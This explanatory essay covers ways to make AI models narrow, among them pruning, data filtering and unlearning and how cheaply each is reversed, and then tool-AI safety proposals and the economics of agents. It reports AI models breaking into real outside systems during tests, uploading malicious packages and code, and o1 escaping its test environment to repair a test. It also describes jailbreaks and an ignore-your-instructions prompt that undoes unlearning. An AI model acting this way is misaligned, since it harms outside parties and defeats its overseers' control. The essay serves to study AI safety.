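The square root measures the overall size of one neuron's weights. It pulls them towards zero just as strongly when they are small, so neurons the task does not need shrink to zero. After 10,000 steps with λ at 0.001, the researchers could delete more neurons than before, and the second family did not come back at any level of pruning.

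### Pruning against distillation

In distillation on one domain, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model using only examples from that domain. If the student starts with random weights, it has no skills from earlier training to remove, but it has to learn everything from scratch.

Michaud and colleagues compared the methods on recognising handwritten even digits. Their general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and was 98.7 per cent accurate. They required every narrow network to reach 97 per cent accuracy. At a given size, the pruned networks needed fewer training examples than networks distilled or trained from scratch. With fewer than 25 neurons, only pruning reached the threshold reliably.

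They then specialised Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, in predicting Python code. Pruning quickly raised the loss, but a little further training on Python brought it back down. The group-sparsity penalty made the model easier to prune, but pruning without it and then retraining was more efficient. For a given size and amount of new data, pruned models did much better than models distilled from an 8-billion-parameter Llama or trained from scratch. Pruning had an advantage in this comparison because the pruned models inherited Meta's pretraining, while the others started from random weights. The researchers call the result tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each size.

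Deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores, once the models had trained further. The scores apparently did not identify a separate set of Python neurons. Michaud and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that developers can shrink a general model to fit one task, but they did not test what else the pruned language models could do, so it doesn't show whether pruning removes the other skills. *PruneForget* (2026) addresses that problem by preferentially deleting weights that hold unwanted information. It beat earlier combinations of pruning and unlearning, though only on image models.

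Michaud and colleagues suggest that the prospects for making a capable model narrow depend on what its general ability consists of. If the model has learned many separate skills, developers should be able to transfer one of them to a small network. But if its ability comes from a single algorithm, developers may find it much harder to make a narrow model as strong as the general one.

### Filtering the pretraining data

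Filtering training data prevents a model from learning a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a general model, extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their stronger filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the pretraining set. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

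The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored at chance on the harder of two tests of hazardous knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. But filters also discard harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the biology classifier is set to catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of what it flags is hazardous.

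Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents discards less useful training data. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) used it to remove medicine while trying to keep biology. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal on biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

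The effect of filtering training data survives a good deal of further training. The models that O'Brien and colleagues built resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, over ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data to be the bigger obstacle, because the collection they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

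That obstacle disappears where the data are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without proteins from viruses. These models are already specialized, handling only protein sequences, but some of what they learn could help someone design a dangerous virus. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins, especially the larger models, but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Training on the missing sequences then restored the average performance of even the largest model for at most $79, using roughly 0.4 per cent of the computing power that pretraining had taken.

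Filtering training data also cannot keep information out of the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Filtering seems to work better for precise facts than for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn without seeing any particular document.

Filtering one subject out of the pretraining data leaves the model general in everything else. To get a model that knows only medicine, a developer would have to filter out nearly all the ordinary text that teaches language and common knowledge. The developer also has to repeat pretraining for every combination of subjects.

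Two newer methods address the cost of repetition and wrong labels by confining a subject to removable parts of the network. Shilov and colleagues reserved certain neurons for biology, let articles labelled as biology change only those neurons, and set the neurons to zero after training. An unlabelled biology article still tends to change mostly the reserved neurons, so labelling errors do less harm than with a filter. The method slowed learning of other subjects by 6 per cent.

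Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own small module. By switching modules off, they got five different models from one training run instead of five separate runs. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those of filtering. But their recovery tests used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what they removed.

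### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is usually much cheaper, because it starts from a finished model. Most methods need a list of what to forget. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, instead specified what to keep, medicine or mathematics, and made the model forget everything else. They minimised

λ × E[log p(x)] + (1 − λ) × E[−log p(y)].

Here x is text the model generates, y is an example from the subject to keep, and p is the probability the model assigns to a text. The first term makes the model's own text less likely, which pushes its predictions towards giving every token the same probability. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning. When the predictions are almost uniform, separate software returns a fixed refusal.

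The table gives percentages for OLMo-2-7B, the largest of the four models they tested, before and after they kept only medicine.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple-choice questions | 50.6 | 47.5 |
| Simple science questions | 76.3 | 47.9 |
| Exam questions from 57 subjects | 44.2 | 23.1 |
| School mathematics problems | 71.3 | 0.4 |
| Success of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training) | 29.2 | 0.3 |

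The model kept nearly all of its medical ability but lost its mathematical ability. Guessing would score 25 on the exam questions. The model still answered some science questions, and the general questions that the researchers' models could still answer often concerned health or biology. Fine-tuning on medicine alone had the opposite effect on safety, raising the success rate of jailbreaks on OLMo-2-7B to about 46 per cent.

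The forgetting was shallow, though. After Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of the narrowed models on 400 ordinary examples, attacks succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. They recommend the method only where nobody will train the model further.

An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why unlearning is so easy to undo. The researchers trained a model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then trained it to copy the outputs of a model that had seen only English. The two models ended up giving almost identical outputs, but the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A randomly initialized network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Copying had changed the bilingual model's behaviour but left much of its Korean in the weights.

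Lee and colleagues therefore unlearn first and distil afterwards. To save computing power, they damage the old network instead of starting with a new one:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

The damaged network is then trained to imitate the unlearned one. A larger α makes the removal last longer but requires more training. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data did, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power. The method needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the data.

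The loss of ordinary ability was clearer in a realistic test. When the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from Google's Gemma-2-2B, its score on a broad exam fell by 4.88 per cent. They suspect they trained it too little, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much data as its original pretraining did.

*DUET* (2026) trains a student model to imitate a teacher that has been prompted to act as if it did not know a subject, which takes less compute than retraining the teacher. A second prompt telling the model to ignore its instructions undid the effect in the teacher but not in the student. The test used only prompts, so it does not show whether retraining could restore the student's knowledge of the subject.

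### Unable or not permitted

Forbidding a model to do something does not remove its ability to do it. Anthropic acknowledges that two of its own safeguards, training models to refuse harmful requests and screening their inputs and outputs, do not change the knowledge stored in the models.

An unlearned model often fails when asked but keeps much of what it needs to succeed. A refusal or a low test score doesn't show whether the model has really lost the ability. A better test is to train the model on the missing subject and compare its progress with that of a model that never learned it. When Shilov and colleagues did this for biology, the model needed 13 million tokens to recover after ordinary unlearning, 85 to 92 million after filtering, and 92 million after they deleted the reserved neurons.

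Even the filtered models recovered, so "unable" only means that a model can't do something without a certain amount of further data and computing power. How thorough the removal must be depends on who can change the weights. A hospital's patients can only send prompts to its medical assistant, so shallow unlearning may be sufficient against them. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, and removal that costs $80 to reverse is weak protection against a determined attacker.

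### The general model behind the narrow one

A general model has to exist before anyone can prune it, remove knowledge from it or use it to train another model. Sasaki and colleagues tried to do without one by training a network, starting from random weights, on only the examples they wanted to keep. The network never learned to produce basic language and scored close to zero.

Data filtering is a partial exception, because the developer never has to create a version of the model that has the hazardous knowledge. But the filtered model is still general, and the filters relied on other general models. Rathi and Radford, for instance, used Google's Gemma and Anthropic's Claude to label the text used to train their filter. With the modular method of Roland and colleagues, the developer keeps the complete network, and a thief who copied it could switch on every module.

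A developer could delete the general model once the narrow one is finished, but it would need another general model to make the next version, and specialised models can become outdated within months. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to keep the general model, and has to protect it for as long as it does. Specialised models trained from scratch on their own kind of data, such as GraphCast and the protein models, don't depend on a general model in this way, but few fields have enough data for this approach.

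## Safety strategies built on narrow tools

Some AI safety researchers fear that a highly capable AI could pursue its own goals and that people would be unable to stop it. Several of them have proposed getting the benefits of AI from tools instead. Some of these proposals limit what a system can do, while others would allow a model with very broad abilities as long as it does not act on its own. Commentators often treat the two kinds of proposal as one idea.

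### Five proposals

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, gave the best-known early account of tool AI. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a research group that hoped to build a safe AI agent. His example, in a passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool only displays the answer, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could leave out the instructions to act even in an AI with general intelligence, so his tool AI need not be narrow.

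*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services, in which each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component. Some services develop new services, so the whole collection could eventually cover every task without any single system having to do them all. Drexler also separates products from the process that develops them, so a translation system never needs the ability to rewrite itself. The services have narrow tasks but may have broad knowledge. A perfect translator, for instance, would benefit from knowing psychology, history and engineering. Drexler also allows agents as products with limited jobs, such as driverless cars.

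The physicist Max Tegmark uses the term "tool AI" for any AI that stays under human control and helps people reach particular goals. His essay, *The Hopium Wars* (2024), counts driverless cars and current military AI as tools. Under his proposal, companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, would stay off the market until its makers could give a numerical guarantee of safety. The rules would also cover development, because an uncontrollable AGI could do harm before anyone sold it.

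The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high capability. In his essay Keep The Future Human, he would allow systems with one of these properties and, with much more care, systems with two. He wants guaranteed limits on what autonomous systems can do. He defines a guarantee as a probability of failure together with a reason to believe that number, ideally a mathematical proof.

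Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would be general, but it would have no goals in the world and take no actions. It could help scientists and also check other companies' agents, estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

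| Proposal | Broad ability in one system? | Autonomous action? | What would keep dangerous agents out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Yes | No | Programmers' caution, plus security measures |
| Drexler's AI services | Not needed | Yes, on bounded tasks | Services are more practical, plus safety guidelines |
| Tegmark's tool AI | Yes, if controllable | Yes, if controllable | National safety standards |
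| Aguirre's tool AI | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits | Law and caps on computing power |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Yes | No | Scientist AI checks each agent's actions |

None of the five tests requires training on narrow data. GraphCast would easily pass them all, but a very general model that only answers questions might pass them too.

Tegmark's definition of a tool as an AI that people can control also makes "tools are safer than AGI" true by definition, and a controllable AGI would count as a tool. The definition doesn't help an engineer decide whether to limit a system's knowledge, its tasks or its freedom to act. It works better as a legal standard, because it places the burden of proof on the company. Tegmark compares it with the approval of jet engines, whose makers have to show a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent per hour. But nobody yet knows how to calculate such a figure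 for a general agent, so in practice the standard would ban general agents for an unknown length of time.

### The argument they share

The case for relying on narrow tools usually has four premises:

1. Narrow tools can deliver most of the benefits of AI.
2. Developers can build them without first building a dangerous general system.
3. People can control them more easily than general agents.
4. Users will choose them, or governments will enforce rules against the alternative.

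The premises support one another. If tools are much less useful than agents, for example, fewer users will choose them and governments will find the rules harder to maintain.

### How much tools can deliver

Tegmark claims that tools can do almost everything that people are excited about, including finding new medicines and preventing road deaths. Aguirre adds that the world already has millions of capable scientists, who need better instruments more than they need artificial colleagues. He points out that AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. He admits that cures for some diseases would come later without AGI and calls this "a real cost".

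The evidence for this premise is strong where specialized systems have plenty of exact data, as with protein structures and weather. It is weak in programming and mathematics, where general models lead. Driving falls in between because it is a narrow task but, as Aguirre concedes in a footnote, doing it reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world. Waymo gets some of that knowledge from a model built on Gemini.

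There may also be too many tasks to build a narrow tool for each. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent researcher Gwern, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could write special-purpose software for every job in a modern economy, and that even if it were possible, some of the jobs would change before the programmers had finished. Drexler's answer is to automate the development of services. This deals well with the number of tasks, but the system doing the development would have to be excellent at programming and research, which are fields where breadth has helped. That system could become very general even if its products stayed narrow.

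### RAND's two economies

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated what an economy would give up by refusing agents. The report compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace workers and researchers, and the number of agents can grow with spending on computers. Output in Tool World is

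Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α),

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and α, set at 0.35, is the share of output that goes to capital. In Agent World it is

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωM))^(1−α),

where M is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of human workers that each one can replace, between 1 and 10. Agents also do research, which raises A.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Growth averaged 5.8 per cent a year with agents and 2.0 per cent with tools, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was 2.6 points. By 2045 the economy with agents was about 3.6 times larger on average. That average owes a lot to a few runs in which agents made the economy hundreds of times larger or more. A median run is less dramatic, since

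(1.046 / 1.020)²⁰ ≈ 1.65,

which makes the economy with agents about 65 per cent larger after 20 years. In about 2 per cent of runs, Tool World grew slightly faster, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

Agent World's lead follows largely from the definitions, which is why Sytsma calls it unsurprising. The size of the human population limits Tool World, while Agent World can add workers by buying computers. In the model, tools directly raise the productivity of researchers but not of ordinary workers, which leaves out a tool that lets one clerk do the work of five. Tools make researchers 10 to 90 per cent more productive, whereas one agent can do the research of up to 20 people. With those settings, tools add just 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

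The model also assumes that the agents are safe, that each is at least as productive as an average worker, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or unrest. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound on the gains, not a forecast.

The most important limitation for choosing between specialists and general models is that the equations contain no measure of breadth. RAND describes the tools as narrow and the agents as general, but in the equations they differ in whether they can replace a person. A driverless taxi is narrow but belongs in Agent World because it replaces a driver, while a model that knows all of medicine but only advises doctors belongs in Tool World. The 3.8 points are therefore an estimate of the loss from forbidding autonomy. They do not apply to Tegmark's proposal, which allows driverless cars, or to Drexler's, which allows agents with bounded tasks.

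Sytsma also calculated how large the safety benefits of Tool World would have to be to make up for the lost output. The answer was between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. The higher figure comes from the mildest dislike of risk in the report, which values output by its square root. In that case Tool World would need 23 per cent more output to be as good as Agent World. Suppose now that agents add a probability p of destroying all output at the start. The two worlds are equally good when

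(1 − p) × √1.23 = 1,

which gives a p of about 10 per cent. Someone who accepts the model's figures and thinks the added risk is higher than that should prefer tools. With a stronger dislike of risk, the formula treats the loss of everything as infinitely bad, so any added chance of it would favour tools. These figures count only output up to 2045. If the difference in growth continued after that, the safety benefits would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times one year's GDP.

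### Tools without a dangerous general model

Weather and protein models satisfy the second premise, but most specialised language models are built from a general model. For those language models, the premise can hold only if the general model is safe enough to exist.

Under Aguirre's proposal, a developer with a fixed allowance of computing power could use half for broad pretraining and half for training on a small range of tasks. He expects this to produce superhuman skill in those tasks, supported by general ability close to a human's. A legal cap on computing power would limit how capable the model could become through broad pretraining.

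Such a cap is hard to set for two reasons. Better training methods get more ability out of the same computation, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and systems improve while governments deliberate. In 2025 Aguirre judged that tools were probably manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the best systems of that time. General models have since proved open conjectures in mathematics, so a company that specialises one of today's best models starts from well above that level. Aguirre also warns that pushing hard on capability, generality or autonomy tends to raise the other two, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

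Drexler considers what developers could do if they had a powerful system they did not trust. They could rerun its development with variations and have it produce compact learning programs, rewarding small size so heavily that they have no room for unwanted knowledge. Those programs could then learn specific tasks from chosen data. This might make good use of a dangerous system, but it abandons the premise that nobody has to build one.

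### Whether tools are easier to control

Narrow ability gives the clearest safety advantage. A weather model cannot write malicious software, no matter what its operator requests or how badly someone configures its computer. The advantage is smaller for a specialised language model that keeps many of the general model's other abilities.

Karnofsky's proposal relies on a person deciding whether to follow each suggestion. Gwern points out that the person may miss a dangerous flaw, especially if the system's summary leaves out a plan's main drawback, and that people check less carefully as they come to trust a system. Tools can also affect the world without acting themselves. Millions of drivers follow Google Maps, which changes the traffic it predicts, and Gwern assumes that Google tests variations on its users and keeps those that increase use. On this view, even Google Maps, Karnofsky's own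 example of a tool, behaves partly like an agent. The point about influence is fair, but it does not show that Google Maps would resist if Google tried to change it, which is the kind of behaviour that worries safety researchers most.

*Tools want to become agents* describes a more specific worry about planning. When someone tells a capable tool to find the best plan for reaching a goal with the resources available, the AI itself is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The person could refuse, but that would mean knowingly choosing a worse plan, and a company under pressure from competitors might not keep doing that for long.

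Developers can also easily switch a general model between answering questions and acting as an agent by changing the software around it. A chatbot that only answers questions is close to what Karnofsky described, and his claim that a general system can work this way has held up well. But the chatbot lacks autonomy because of how someone chose to use the model, and a different user can choose otherwise.

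Agents caused serious problems for their developers in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports a similar case involving a Meta model.

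In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

These cases are strong evidence against relying on bounded use alone. The boundary consisted of configuration and instructions, and when it failed, the models could still break into computers. A model without that ability would have done no damage after the same mistake. But the testers had asked the models to attack something, and a narrow hacking agent, which nobody tested under the same conditions, might well have broken into the same systems. The incidents therefore support removing dangerous abilities and limiting autonomy, but they are weaker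 evidence on whether breadth itself causes the problem.

### Gwern and Drexler on competition

Gwern argues that agents will beat tools in the market even if tools are safer. Part of the argument concerns speed. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, then speeding up everything else can make the process at most

1/h

times faster. When human review takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed. At a tenth of the time, the limit is ten. The faster the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the reviewer.

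People may also make the results worse. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which human players work with chess programs. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players helped by choosing among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided a growing share of games. Similarly, in one medical trial, doctors with access to AI wrote worse treatment plans than many AI systems did alone.

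Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more than one that receives a fixed set of data. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves and superhuman strength only after playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent with enough data should never do worse than a tool, since it can always choose to only give advice and can learn when that is best.

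This half of the argument is weaker as an objection to narrow tools. AlphaGo could play only Go, so its history shows that a narrow system benefits from acting but doesn't show any benefit from breadth. It also acted inside a simulated game during training, and the finished program could have advised a human player who chose every move. The short proof ignores the harm from mistakes and the effort and expense of testing and approving a system that is allowed to act. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

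*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says AI companies are trying to make their systems more like agents because users want it and it makes business sense. It adds that training for effectiveness also pushes systems toward acting like agents, and cites the time OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

Drexler expects the market to favour services. In his view, customers want a translated document or a safe journey, and a self-improving, all-purpose agent offers them nothing extra. A stable product with one job is easier to test, and engineers can reuse its parts. Services also learn efficiently. A company that pools the records of N driverless cars gathers experience N times as fast as it would from one car, and the training cost per car falls to 1/N.

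Drexler accepts that AI will control some decisions that must be made quickly, such as trading shares or steering a missile. He thinks strategic decisions are different, because they take weeks or years and quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders lose little by keeping the final choice. This answers Gwern's point about speed well wherever a decision takes much longer than its review. It does not answer Gwern's point about errors, because a leader may choose the worst of several good options or approve whatever comes first on the list.

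Developments since 2019 support Drexler's description of AI products more than his reasons for expecting them to be safe. UpDoc, Waymo's cars and HetMedAgent all combine components that do separate jobs. In his follow-up, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not foreseen. But many services now rely on a few general models, and OpenAI has told users of its retired programming models to move to a general one. Companies also benefit from pooling experience across every kind of task.

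For safety, Drexler wants services to check one another, with one system proposing a plan and an independent one looking for faults. If both run on the same general model, they are likely to miss the same faults, making the check less reliable than it appears. Drexler also warns that combinations of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone planning it.

He also doubts that the market would be enough. People have wanted to build AGI for a long time, and he expects somebody to do it "unless actively prevented". Comprehensive services would make it easier, since they would include the service of building agents. He sees agents that people set up to make as much money as possible as a particularly difficult problem.

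### Winning the market or restricting the alternative

Some safety strategies depend on narrow tools being a better purchase than general models. These strategies are attractive because they require no government action, but the tools would have to outcompete general models in nearly every field. Even if every hospital bought specialised systems and every weather service ran its own model, a company could still build a dangerous general agent to write software or do AI research, and sell it profitably. The successes of specialised systems in forecasting and protein structure benefit users in those fields but do little to prevent this. The most important fields for such a strategy are those where general agents earn the most, including programming, where specialised systems have fared badly.

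Other strategies restrict the alternative by law, as Tegmark and Aguirre propose. The tools then need not be the best available. They only have to be good enough for people to tolerate the rule, and the rule has to be enforceable. A company that cares only about money will obey if

d × P > G,

where d is the chance that regulators detect a violation, P is the penalty and G is what the company gains by violating the rule. If a forbidden agent would bring in $100 million and regulators catch one violator in five, the penalty has to exceed $500 million. The better general agents become compared with tools, the larger G is, so competitiveness still matters under a ban.

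Governments face the same temptation on a larger scale. In the median run of Sytsma's model, letting agents multiply one year earlier was worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP. The model leaves out rival countries, which would probably add to the pressure. Tegmark replies that nobody wins a race to AGI, because whoever builds it first loses control of it. On his account, the United States and China would each forbid AGI for their own protection, as both already forbid unsafe medicines, and could then press other countries to do the same.

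This works only if the leaders of both countries believe that AGI would be uncontrollable. A government that expects to control it will see something closer to RAND's Agent World. The comparison with medicines is also imperfect, because a country gains no military advantage by selling dangerous drugs to its own patients.

Regulators would need something they can measure. Counting the tasks a system can do is difficult, and anyone with access to a model can add the software that makes it autonomous. Computing power is easier to monitor because few companies own enough chips to train a leading model. Aguirre also thinks a cap on computing power would give companies more reason to build systems from separate, understandable parts, which takes more engineering than training one enormous network.

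Governments have shown that they can stop a particular model. The US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models out of use worldwide, though only for 19 days. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. Governments cannot recall a model once its weights are public, so they have to restrict it before release. Medical device rules limit approved products to a bounded use, but companies have kept many open-ended assistants outside those rules. Companies would look for exemptions from a law on tool AI in the same way.

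A government could also leave general agents legal but make developers pay for all the harm their systems cause, including harm to people who never bought them. A less capable but more predictable tool would then compete better. This approach suits frequent, moderate harms, but it is of little use against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible or leave nobody to sue it.

Bengio's guard would work alongside agents, so it would not require banning or outcompeting them. Companies would still have to run it, and it would add cost and delay to every action it checked. It would also have to predict the consequences of an agent's plan at least as well as the agent does, so its developers would have to keep up with the companies building agents. A law could require companies to use the guard, but making it good enough would take money and research.
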